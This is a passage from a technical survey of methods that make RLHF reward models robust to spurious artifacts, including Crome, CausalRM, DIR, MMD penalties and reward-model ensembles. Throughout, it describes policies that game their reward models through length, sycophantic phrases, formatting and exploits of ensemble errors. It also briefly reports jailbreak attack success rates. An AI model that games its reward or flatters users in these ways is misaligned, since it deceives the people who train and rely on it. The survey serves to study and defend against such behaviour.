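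Jailbreak prompts account for much of that difference. Crome gained 51, 50 and 28 points on three of the four jailbreak transformations, and an average of about 4 points on the 19 other transformations. It lost 31 points on one of those 19, which adds the losing code after the winning code and the winning code after the losing code, where the added code never runs.

The benchmark's own measure of robustness is the percentage by which accuracy falls from the original examples to the transformed ones. The drop was 19.8% for Crome, 21.5% for RRM and 21.8% for the ordinary model. By this measure, Crome is only slightly more robust to rewording, and most of its lead comes from higher accuracy on the original examples.

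### Effects on the policy

For best-of-n, the 9-billion-parameter pairwise models chose among answers that Gemma-2-9B-IT had written to 2,985 RewardBench prompts. GPT-4 then compared Crome's choices with RRM's.

| n | Crome wins | RRM wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.03% | 14.13% | 57.84% |
| 8 | 34.36% | 17.19% | 48.45% |
| 16 | 41.14% | 20.40% | 38.46% |
| 32 | 45.46% | 22.01% | 32.53% |

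The results against the ordinary model were nearly the same. Crome's margin over RRM widened with n, but only because ties became rarer. At every n, Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that had a winner, so its choices did not improve relative to RRM's as optimization pressure rose. Even n = 32 allows at most 2.5 nats of KL divergence.

Safety got worse under every reward model as the number of candidate answers (n) grew, though least under Crome. WildGuardTest includes harmful prompts, some of them disguised, and counts an attack as successful when the chosen answer complies. From n = 2 to n = 32, the attack success rate rose from 32.8% to 42.1% with the ordinary model, from 32.5% to 41.7% with RRM and from 32.2% to 39.4% with Crome. All three refused about 6% of harmless prompts at n = 32. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the answers chosen with Crome were correct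 more often than those chosen with either baseline, though all the plotted accuracies were within about four points of each other.

The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds an experiment with DPO. In each of three rounds, the policy generated four answers per prompt and trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. On AlpacaEval-2, Crome's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9%, against 56.2% for RRM and 52.4% for the ordinary model. RRM was slightly ahead on raw win rate, at 79.6% against 78.5%. Crome's answers were only 4% shorter than those from ordinary training, and RRM's were longer, although RRM had made answers much shorter in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The effect of these methods on length evidently depends on the data or the training recipe.

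### What the tie pairs contribute

The team tried four kinds of tie pair:

- **Irrelevant question:** two answers to one question, placed under another.
- **Paraphrase:** an answer and a reworded version of it.
- **Aligned:** the chosen answer and a version of the rejected one, rewritten to match its causal attributes but keep its own artifacts.
- **Mixed:** irrelevant-question and aligned pairs in equal numbers.

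The table shows how many points each version of Crome gained or lost relative to RRM.

| Tie pairs | RewardBench average | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +13.5 | +7.0 | +9.2 |
| Irrelevant question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +13.2 | +7.2 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +13.6 | +6.8 | +9.9 |
| Aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +13.8 | +4.5 | +12.5 |
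| Mixed | +4.6 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 | +11.3 |

In Srivastava and colleagues' results, reward models trained with paraphrase or aligned ties score slightly lower on RewardBench than models trained without ties, and those trained with irrelevant-question ties score lower on reWordBench. These results contradict their claim that every kind of tie pair improves on having none. The rewritten pairs alone produce essentially all of the gain in Safety and Reasoning.

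Irrelevant-question ties, which the team chose for the final method, improve results almost only on Chat Hard, where RRM also made most of its gain in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They do less to counter artifacts in relevant answers. According to the paper's appendix, if a reward model has come to favor bullet points, these ties teach it to reward them only when the answer is relevant. RRM fails to exclude the same relevance-first strategy. Aligned ties address this problem directly because they compare two relevant answers of supposedly equal quality, and they did best on reWordBench. However, the oracle matches the answers' attributes only approximately.

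### The theorem and its assumption about artifacts

The June 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues includes a theorem on why rewriting should work even when artifacts far outnumber causal attributes. The ICLR version leaves it out and lists formal guarantees as future work. The theorem assumes that:

- every causal attribute and artifact is either present or absent
- true quality is a weighted sum of causal attributes and of products of two of them, with few nonzero weights
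- the learned reward may also use artifacts, including products of an artifact with another artifact or with a causal attribute
- each rewrite flips exactly one causal attribute
- artifacts are not descendants of causal attributes, so flipping an attribute never changes an artifact

The reward model in the theorem is a regression that finds the weights with the smallest total absolute size that fit the quality differences exactly. With high probability, its error is at most about

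T · (1/k + √(log(k + ℓ)/m))

where k is the number of causal attributes, ℓ the number of artifacts and m the number of rewritten pairs. T is the total size of the true weights that remain after setting aside the largest ones, whose number is proportional to k. If few enough weights are nonzero, T is zero and the regression recovers them exactly. Artifacts enter only through a logarithm, so having many more of them barely raises the bound.

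The result depends mostly on the last assumption, that artifacts don't change between an answer and its rewrite. If that holds, artifacts can't explain why one is better. But such pairs don't limit the weight of an artifact that affects the score independently of other features, since its contribution to the two scores cancels. The regression gives it a weight of zero only because it penalizes large weights. Crome's reward model has no such penalty, and it also trains on the original pairs, in which artifacts do vary and do predict the label.

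The assumption also conflicts with the preprint's own discussion of tie pairs, according to which changing a causal attribute can change an artifact, as when an answer's length changes with its clarity. In the global warming example, making the rejected answer more accurate also made it longer. Training on such a pair rewards accuracy and length together, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The team uses irrelevant-question ties to correct for artifacts that change with an attribute, but the theorem covers only the rewritten pairs, so it doesn't guarantee that this correction works.

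### Whether the gain is copied from the oracle

Gemini 2.0 Flash identifies the attributes, writes the new answers and in effect decides which of two versions is better. Crome might therefore improve a reward model simply by training it on a stronger model's judgments, in which case the causal design would matter little. Srivastava and colleagues give three replies to this objection.

Their main reply is to repeat the experiment with a weaker oracle, the open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. Crome still beat RRM, by 85.15% to 82.53% on RewardBench and 67.90% to 64.68% on reWordBench, where it won on 18 of 23 transformations. It did worse than RRM on Chat Hard, by 68.75% to 72.04%. So the method doesn't need Gemini, but the improvement over ordinary training was only about 60% as large as with Gemini on both benchmarks, so the oracle's knowledge clearly matters. In a sample of 50 prompts, about 3.6 of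 the five attributes named by each oracle overlapped on average, so the difference may lie more in the quality of the rewriting than in the choice of attributes.

The team also tested the oracles as judges. Gemini scored 84.96% on RewardBench and Gemma 82.96%, while the reward models trained with their help scored 87.90% and 85.20%. The team concludes that Crome does more than copy the oracle's preferences, but the scores rule out only a narrow kind of copying. When an oracle inserts an error into an answer, it is clear which version is worse without judging them, so labels from its rewrites can be more reliable than labels from its verdicts. The knowledge would still come from the oracle. The scores may also understate the oracles' ability, because the team tested them without attribute lists or special prompting.

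The final test matched costs. Generating the rewrites cost about $120, compared with $300 for training an RRM. Giving RRM up to 50% more data to offset the cost of the rewrites left its accuracy unchanged, so the rewrites improve accuracy more than additional pairs of the kind RRM already uses. None of these tests compares Crome with a reward model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs labelled by the oracle, which would separate the benefit of single-attribute rewriting from that of the information the oracle supplies. The closest test replaced the causal attributes with five fixed surface features, such as emoji and length. Accuracy fell, so the choice of attributes to rewrite matters.

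### Separating content from length

Crome is designed to work without naming specific artifacts. Developers who already know which artifact they want to remove can instead rewrite answers to vary that artifact. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) does this for length, using two kinds of counterfactual rewrite. One keeps the content and changes the length, for example by adding or cutting filler. The other keeps the length and worsens the content, for example by replacing facts.

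The team took 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer, had GPT-4o-mini write about 945,000 rewrites, and checked whether these flipped a reference reward model's preferences. For example, if the model prefers a long answer A to a shorter answer B, but prefers B once A has been cut to B's length with its content intact, length apparently decided the original choice. The team called a pair length-biased if more than half of its rewrites caused a flip, which was true of 47% of pairs.

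For those pairs, they trained reward models to prefer B to the shortened A, and to prefer A to a version of the same length with worse content. This came to 412,286 training pairs. The label in favor of B is questionable. The original preference was for A, and the evidence against it is that a reward model's preference flipped after A was shortened. If shortening A removed something useful, the flip was reasonable, but it doesn't show that B was better than the original A.

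Retraining removed the models' preference for longer answers but did not make them good at judging quality. On human comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, the baseline reward model, built on OpenLLaMA-3B, matched the human choice 24.9% of the time. Full retraining raised this to 49.3%, which is no better than chance. It also raised the model's RewardBench average from 48.6% to 50.6%, still about chance, but lowered its accuracy on the Chat category from 71.8% to 49.1%.

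The policies improved far more than these accuracies would suggest. Kim and colleagues trained them with PPO and compared their answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat:

| Reward model for PPO | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| Baseline | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| Baseline, retrained | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

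Shorter answers alone can't explain this, because ODIN's were about as short and did much worse. Perhaps the retrained model detects differences between this policy's answers that RewardBench doesn't measure. The comparison with ODIN may also be too favorable. The team rebuilt ODIN on a small model, and the resulting policy was worse than the one it started from, whereas ODIN did well in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

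### Finding a model's biases and putting them in the losing answers

Developers who don't know which artifacts their reward model favors can search for them. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain in short phrases why a given reward model prefers one answer to another. It tests each explanation by adding the behavior it describes to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. It then trains the explainer to favor explanations that pass both tests. The trained explainer's pass rate on one reward model, FsfairX, was 48%, compared with 36% for GPT-4o, so about half of its explanations were still wrong or unconfirmed.

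To find biases, the team ran the explainer on 50 answer pairs per reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with the human preference. For RM-Mistral-7B this produced six biases:

- padding an answer with redundant explanation
- using polished or technical language
- repeating details from the user's prompt
- adding uses or topics that nobody asked about
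- wording advice more decisively than its substance warrants
- adding precise ranges of uncertainty to seem credible

For each bias, they took 500 preference pairs and had GPT-4o insert the behavior into the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. A second call to GPT-4o checked that the behavior appeared only in the rejected answer and that the chosen answer was still better. Between 528 and 811 pairs per reward model passed this check. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary pairs and retrained each reward model on the result. As a control, they retrained another copy of each model on the same total number of ordinary pairs.

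The table gives accuracy for the original model, the control and the targeted version, in that order. RewardHackBench and JudgeBiasBench test resistance to misleading features, and JudgeBench tests general accuracy.

| Reward model | RewardHackBench | JudgeBiasBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 | 58.6 / 59.4 / 60.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 | 63.5 / 61.6 / 62.2 |
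| Skywork V2 (1.7B) | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 | 70.7 / 71.5 / 70.3 |

Ordinary data alone, the control, achieved 60% to 70% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. In that benchmark's style category, it matched or slightly outperformed the targeted pairs with all three models. The evidence for targeting is stronger on JudgeBiasBench, where targeting accounted for most of the gain with FsfairX and RM-Mistral-7B. Skywork V2, the strongest of the three at the start, hardly benefited.

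The design could also overcorrect. In every targeted pair, the inserted behavior appears only in the losing answer, so a reward model can lower its loss by penalizing the behavior itself. That would be a mistake for precise uncertainty ranges, which often make an answer better. The ordinary pairs in the mix should limit this effect, but He and colleagues did not optimize a policy against the retrained models, which would be the test most likely to reveal it.

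## Building causal constraints into the training loss

Other methods leave the preference pairs unchanged and add loss terms that limit what the reward model can learn from those pairs. ODIN does this for length alone. The more general methods first define what it means for a score to ignore an artifact.

### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if

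f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

X is the input text, and X(z) is the text as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and nothing else had changed. For a reward model, X is a prompt with a response, and Z might be the response's length. An invariant reward model would give a response the same score if its length alone had been different.

Ordinary data never contain both versions of a text. Counterfactual rewrites try to supply the missing one. Veitch and colleagues instead derived a statistical pattern that every invariant predictor must show in the data that do exist. The pattern depends on how the text, the label Y and the variable Z came to be related:

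| How the data arose | Example | What invariance implies |
|---|---|---|
| The text causes the label, and a hidden common cause links Z to the label | Readers vote on whether a review is helpful; Z is the review's sentiment | The score is independent of Z |
| The label causes the text | A critic's star rating shapes the review; Z is the film's genre | The score is independent of Z among texts with the same label |
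| The text causes the label, but the dataset includes some combinations of Z and label more readily than others | A site keeps only reviews that are either positive or helpful | Same as the row above, provided that Z has no real bearing on the label |

An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that Z doesn't affect. In the first row, that part is unrelated to Z, so the score is too. In the second row, the label affects that part, and the label is correlated with Z. A good predictor's score will therefore be correlated with Z even if the predictor doesn't use Z, and the correlation disappears only among texts with the same label.

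The two conditions are generally incompatible, so developers have to know which one applies. In one experiment, Veitch and colleagues altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews so that they carried information about a random variable. The star rating had shaped the text, so the second row applied. Some of the model's predictions flipped when the altered words changed. Enforcing the condition for that row reduced the flip rate to 1.4%. Enforcing the other condition reduced it to 2.8% at best and badly hurt accuracy. On a more natural dataset of the same causal type, the wrong condition made the model more sensitive to changes in sentiment than it was with no constraint.

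Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient for invariance, because it constrains the distribution of scores over many texts, whereas invariance concerns how each text's score responds to changes in Z. A model that gives every text the same score also satisfies both conditions, so the rest of the loss has to keep the score informative. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) derives the same conditions without assuming that Z is discrete, which would be awkward when Z is length.

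### Matching the scores of short and long answers

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied this idea to reward models. A rater reads two answers and then chooses, so the text causes the label, and their main method enforces the condition in the first row of the table. They sort responses into bins by the artifact, such as ten ranges of length, and penalize differences between the bins' score distributions:

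loss = Bradley-Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(P_m, P_m′)

The sum runs over all pairs of bins, and P_m is the distribution of scores in bin m. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest difference in a function's average between the two distributions, over all functions in a chosen class. With a suitable class, it is zero only if the distributions are identical.

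Suppose two short answers score 0 and 1, and two long answers score 1 and 2. With the similarity function exp(−(a − b)²/2), the average similarity of scores is 0.80 within each bin and 0.59 between bins. The squared MMD is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.59, or about 0.43. If the reward model lowers both long answers' scores by 1, both bins have the same scores and the penalty is zero. The penalty is the same whether the long answers scored higher because of their length or because they were better.

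Like ODIN's length loss, the penalty pools answers to different prompts, which can partly hide a preference for the longer answer to each one. For example, one prompt might have a short answer scoring 0.5 and a medium one scoring 1.5, while another has a medium answer scoring −0.5 and a long one scoring 0.5. The average score is then 0.5 in all three length bins, even though the longer answer to each prompt scores a full point higher. MMD would still detect that the medium scores are more spread out, but it would not show that the averages match only because the difference between the prompts offsets the preference for length.

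Wang and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which compares bins separately among chosen responses and among rejected ones. Their sycophancy experiment shows why the choice matters. They added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the other 20%. Here the label came first and determined where the phrase went, so the second row of the table applies. The following table gives the difference in average score between responses with and without the phrase, for three imaginary reward models:

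| Reward model | All responses | Chosen only | Rejected only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen scores 1, rejected scores 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrase scores 1, no phrase scores 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First model, minus 0.6 for the phrase | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The first model is ideal, but the unconditional penalty is higher for it than for the third model, which gives responses lower scores for containing a harmless phrase. The conditional penalty is zero only for the first model.

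The experimental results followed the same pattern. After PPO, the team sampled 50 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This happened for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the unconditional penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The measure may exaggerate the improvement. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, 19.8% would correspond to a chance of about 97% per response. The prompts also suggested the correct answer, so the experiment tested how often the model used a phrase more than whether it would endorse mistakes.

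In the length experiments, the team compared 60 policies trained on causal reward models, using different penalties and training settings, with 56 policies trained on an ordinary reward model, most of them with a simple deduction for length. The policies trained on causal reward models generally had higher win rates against the starting policy.

Another experiment used reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as food, so that a model could mistake the concept for a sign of approval. The table averages results over three concepts per dataset. Accuracy is measured on reviews that mention the concept, and bias is the average absolute change the concept causes in predictions. Each cell lists results for the ordinary, conditional and unconditional reward models, in that order.

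| Reviews | Accuracy (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 70.1 / 98.6 / 97.7 | 13.9 / 0.6 / 3.8 |
| IMDB | 73.9 / 57.6 / 88.0 | 18.2 / 6.2 / 11.7 |
| Amazon shoes | 67.0 / 82.4 / 65.3 | 9.9 / 1.8 / 2.3 |

Both penalties reduced bias everywhere, but neither was reliably better for accuracy. On IMDB, the conditional version left the policy's accuracy barely above chance, and a policy that guesses shows little bias. The ordinary policies may also have been poorly trained, since an accuracy of about 70% is low for an 8-billion-parameter model classifying reviews as positive or negative.

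The last experiment measured how much a person's age, gender and race shifted a policy's decisions, for example on who should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect was 0.121 with the ordinary reward model, 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the unconditional one, with little change in general quality. The conditional version did worse than the ordinary model on gender when only a name implied it (0.264 against 0.181). Which version did better varied across the four experiments, and Wang and colleagues offer no rule for choosing one in advance.

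### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, aim to remove artifacts that nobody has named. A reward model normally computes its score from a long list of numbers, the embedding, which summarizes the prompt and response. Their method, CausalRM, converts the embedding into two shorter lists and trains each for a different job:

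- **The causal part** has 128 numbers. A linear formula computes the reward from these alone, using the ordinary preference loss. A further term limits how much information they carry, so that only what helps predict preferences is worth keeping.
- **The non-causal part** has 512 numbers. A second linear formula, the adversary, tries to predict preferences from them. Training updates the adversary to succeed and the rest of the network to make it fail, by reversing the sign of the gradient that passes between them. A similar term limits the information in this part too.
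- **A decoder** has to reconstruct the original embedding from both parts together, which discourages the network from simply throwing information away.

The team trained reward models on math solutions and on dialogue, then tested them on similar data (in distribution) and on other benchmarks (out of distribution). GoalRM is an earlier method that trains the representation to distinguish good responses from bad ones. The last two rows show the share of problems that policies solved after PPO; the starting policy solved 66.9% and 80.0%, respectively.

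| Test | Ordinary | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math pairs, in distribution | 67.9 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| Math pairs, out of distribution | 83.0 | 82.2 | 85.6 |
| Dialogue pairs, in distribution | 70.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Dialogue pairs, out of distribution | 59.7 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Policy on math, in distribution | 67.8 | 72.5 | 74.0 |
| Policy on math, out of distribution | 83.1 | 88.5 | 89.6 |

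Reward model accuracy improved only slightly, but the policies scored more than six points higher than those from ordinary training. GoalRM, which has no causal split, achieved most of that improvement too. In dialogue, a judge model chose the CausalRM policy over the ordinary one in 54.8% of in-distribution comparisons and the ordinary one in 12.1%, with the rest tied. Out of distribution, the figures were 51.3% and 16.1%. Two other judge models also chose CausalRM more often.

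Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with ODIN and the MMD penalty, specifying the artifact to remove for the latter two. They grouped correct math solutions by length and measured the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, which was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for MMD and 0.12 for ODIN. They also planted the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in 80% of chosen and 20% of rejected training answers. On in-distribution dialogue test pairs where the phrase appeared at random, CausalRM was 70.6% accurate, compared with 67.1% for MMD, 66.7% for ODIN and 59.2% for an ordinary reward model.

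Another test changed only the final answer of a math solution. When a correct answer was made wrong, CausalRM lowered the solution's score 86.1% of the time, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. This is good evidence that the method does more than make scores vary less, because a reward model could ignore length perfectly and still fail to penalize an error.

It is less clear why the method works. By definition, an artifact predicts the preference label. The adversary therefore pushes artifacts out of the non-causal part, while the preference loss pulls them into the causal part, where they affect the reward. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a predictive artifact from a predictive sign of quality. The paper proves that the right split can be recovered, but only if the data come from several environments across which the artifacts vary and the causal part stays the same. The training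 loss contains no term that compares environments.

Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on math pairs by 3.1 points in distribution and 4.1 out of distribution, and raised sensitivity to length from 0.03 to 0.13. Removing both limits on information lowered accuracy more, by 9.7 and 11.0 points. Perhaps much of the benefit comes from compressing the embedding, while the adversary and decoder make the compression more stable. Compression alone was not enough, though. The policy trained with InfoRM, a method that relies on compression, solved only 48.0% of in-distribution math problems, largely because it stopped giving final answers in the required format.

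*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) also splits the representation into bias-free and spurious parts. When the artifact's correlation with the label varied, a reward model trained on only the bias-free part had much higher worst-case accuracy than one trained on both parts.

### Removing information about a named artifact

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, return to named artifacts with a method called DIR. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another and is zero only when they are independent. The goal is to maximize

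I(predicted preference; prompt and both responses) − λ · I(predicted preference; b)

where b is a label for the artifact, such as whether the chosen response is the longer one. The ordinary preference loss takes care of the first term. For the second, a small classifier q tries to guess b from Δh, the chosen response's embedding minus the rejected one's. The penalty for a batch of pairs is the average over pairs i of

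log q(b_i | Δh_i) − average over j of log q(b_j | Δh_i)

This compares how well the classifier's guess fits the pair's own label and how well it fits labels drawn from the whole batch. If half the labels are "longer" and the classifier always gives the right label a probability of 90%, the penalty is about 1.1. If it can only guess, the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. (The published loss gives the penalty the opposite sign, evidently by mistake, since that would reward the model for revealing the artifact.)

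DIR compares two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can't satisfy it by raising or lowering every score for a prompt, as it partly can with the MMD penalty. Li and colleagues also argue that MMD is too restrictive and may erase real differences between groups of responses. However, they describe MMD as matching chosen responses to rejected ones, whereas Wang and colleagues use it to match bins of the artifact. Li and colleagues did not test the MMD penalty because its code was unavailable.

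Results varied by artifact:

- **Length.** The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct policies trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks, against 63.3% with a leading open reward model and 62.8% before training. Three-quarters of the gain over the starting policy came from one trivia benchmark. Answers shortened from 754 tokens to 679.
- **Sycophancy.** The team added "Yes, you are right." to 40% of the training pairs, in the chosen response 70% of the time. When the phrase appeared in the worse answer of a test pair, DIR was 88.6% accurate, InfoRM 87.2% and an ordinary model 82.6%.
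- **Format.** The team added a few pairs that falsely labelled bold or list formatting as better. The ordinary model then preferred bold text in 89.0% of comparisons and lists in 92.5%. DIR reduced these to 51.2% and 52.0%, close to the ideal of 50%. Deleting the false pairs worked about as well on this measure but lowered all four RewardBench scores.

Combining the constraints weakened each one. With the same planted phrase, the model trained only against sycophancy was 88.6% accurate on the adversarial pairs. Adding a length constraint reduced this to 84.4%, losing most of the gain over ordinary training. Adding the sycophancy constraint to a length-only model raised its correlation with length from 0.42 to 0.44. The combined model still did better than an ordinarily trained model on both artifacts and had the best overall accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and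 incorrect answers.

### What developers must supply, and what they may lose

The methods differ most in what they require before training:

| Method | Information about artifacts | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| MMD penalty | The artifact's value for every response | Bins, penalty strength, conditional or unconditional version |
| DIR | Which response in each pair has the artifact, or more of it | Penalty strength |
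| CausalRM | None | Sizes of the two parts and the weights of four extra loss terms |

Length is easy to measure, but sycophancy in real data has no fixed phrase to search for, so someone would have to label it. *BiasReducer* (2026) reduces this problem by using controlled rewrites to train particular dimensions of a reward model's representation to track named attributes, including sycophancy and confidence. CausalRM and Crome don't need a list of artifacts, though Crome relies on an oracle to identify the causal attributes. Without such a list, developers can't make CausalRM keep a feature that looks like an artifact but matters for their users.

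All of these methods can remove real quality along with an artifact. Veitch and colleagues use the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed and therefore more helpful review. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm must ignore the extra detail, because enthusiasm caused it. They prove that the best invariant predictor can perform worse than one that isn't invariant, even in the worst case over all the settings they consider. The problem is worse if the artifact and quality share a cause. For example, a stronger language model may write answers that are both longer and more accurate, so forcing scores to be independent of length also penalizes accuracy.

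This is probably the usual case, since *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that artifacts tend to carry some information about quality. Li and colleagues' results give some idea of the downside. In RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the incorrect answer has the longer, more elaborate style; in Easy pairs, the correct answer does; and in Normal pairs, the styles match.

| Strength of DIR's length penalty | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
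|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 47.9% | 73.6% | 88.9% | 69.4% |
| λ = 10 | 64.4% | 71.3% | 74.9% | 70.2% |

At λ = 1, the reward model still relied heavily on style, with accuracy 41 points higher on Easy pairs than on Hard ones. Raising λ to 10 closed most of that gap. Much of the fall on Easy pairs came from losing the style shortcut, but accuracy also fell 2.3 points on Normal pairs, where style can't help, which suggests that the model lost some ability to judge content. Accuracy on RewardBench also dropped considerably, and Li and colleagues chose λ = 1 for their main experiments.

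One way to avoid this drawback is to strengthen the signal that should count without targeting artifacts directly. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) estimates how well a response matches the intention behind its prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the response, and adds this estimate to the loss. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.6% with a 9-billion-parameter model. But like mixing prompts and answers, this method favors relevance and may do little to help the model choose between two relevant answers.

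Another approach is to require invariance only where the attribute is irrelevant. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) does this for demographic information, but trains the policy instead of the reward model. It uses about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ in a person's demographic details, each labeled for whether those details change what a correct response requires. For example, a person's age may matter to a medical question but not to a request for help with a cover letter. The training equalizes expected rewards only across pairs where the details should make no difference.

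## Combining several reward models and penalizing their disagreement

Developers can train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task, score every response with all of them, and give less reward where the scores disagree. The disagreement is meant to show which scores are wrong, which developers can't tell from a single reward model, even one trained with constraints on its loss. They don't have to name any artifacts or edit the preference data.

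### Why disagreement can reveal an error

Reward models that fit the preference data equally well can give very different scores to responses unlike those in the data, and ordinary tests don't show which model to trust. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds and optimized against each one separately. The model with the highest loss on held-out data was not overoptimized, while others with lower losses were.

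If the reward models err on different responses, a response that scores high because of one model's error will get ordinary scores from the others. The policy then cannot benefit from that error without making the models disagree.

Even a plain average helps. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error of J models:

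σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Here σ² is the variance of each model's error and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two models. For five models with uncorrelated errors, the result is σ²/5. If quality has the same variance as each model's error, a 2-point lead in score from one model corresponds to an expected quality improvement of 1 point. Averaging five models with uncorrelated errors raises that to 1.67 points. With a correlation of 0.5, five models raise it only to 1.25 points, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1.33.

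Afrin and Shihab also prove that in best-of-n, the selected response's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. This limit leaves out any error that affects all responses to a prompt equally, and the proof assumes that very large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution. For n = 12,500 and σ = 1, the limit is 4.3 points for one model and 1.9 for five with uncorrelated errors.

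Reducing reward-model error matters most when the KL penalty is weak. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy tuned on the true reward with one tuned on a flawed estimate. The gap in true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with the inverse of the KL penalty. If the models' errors average out to zero, tuning on the mean of n models shrinks the gap at a rate of 1/√n. Averaging more models does not remove an error they all share.

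### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues tested three rules for turning the scores r₁, …, r_k of k reward models into one reward:

- **Mean:** the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** the minimum of the scores.
- **Variance penalty:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The following table applies them to four invented answers to the same prompt, each scored by five models. The last column uses λ = 0.5.

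| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Exploit of two models | 6.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 5.0 | 2.50 | 0.40 | −0.55 |
| Answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |
| Better answer that one model misjudges | 3.0, 3.1, 0.3, 2.9, 3.2 | 2.50 | 0.30 | 1.89 |

The mean ranks the exploit above the honest answer because two large errors outweigh three accurate scores. A single error would be enough if it were large enough. The minimum ranks the exploit below the honest answer, since an exploit earns a high reward only if every model overrates it. The variance penalty also ranks it lower, as it would at any λ above about 0.08.

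The answer that all five models overrate wins under every rule. Afrin and Shihab prove that no rule based only on the scores can prevent this. If a feature adds a point to every model's score without improving the answer, the scores are the same as if the feature had improved the answer by a point and the models were right. Telling the two cases apart requires outside evidence, such as human ratings. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that shared errors also occur in practice.

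The last row shows a drawback of the cautious rules. Four models give a better answer a high score, and one scores it too low. The mean ranks it above the honest answer, but both cautious rules rank it below, and the minimum even ranks it below the exploit. The minimum is therefore as vulnerable to one model that scores too low as the mean is to one that scores far too high.

The variance penalty can be tuned between these extremes by changing λ, but a value that suits one ensemble may be useless for another, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a recommendation system, penalizes the standard deviation instead of the variance, with a weight of only 0.01. That penalty would leave the exploit in the table at 2.48, well ahead of the honest answer, though its effect in the actual system depends on the scale of that system's scores.

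### Giving the models a common zero point

Taking the minimum of several reward models' scores makes sense only if the scores share the same zero point. Bradley-Terry training doesn't guarantee this, because adding a different constant C(x) to a model's scores for each prompt x doesn't change its loss.

Suppose the first model in the example scores every answer to this prompt 10 points lower. It now scores the honest answer −8 and the exploit −4.

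| Rule | Honest answer | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | −8.00 | −4.00 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | −8.01 | −3.55 |

The mean still favors the exploit by half a point, because the constant lowers both averages equally. The two cautious rules now favor the exploit too. The minimum is now the first model's score, which the exploit raises. The variance penalty fails because raising that score brings it closer to the others and reduces the disagreement. Standardizing each model's scores over the whole dataset would not fix this, because the constants can differ from prompt to prompt.

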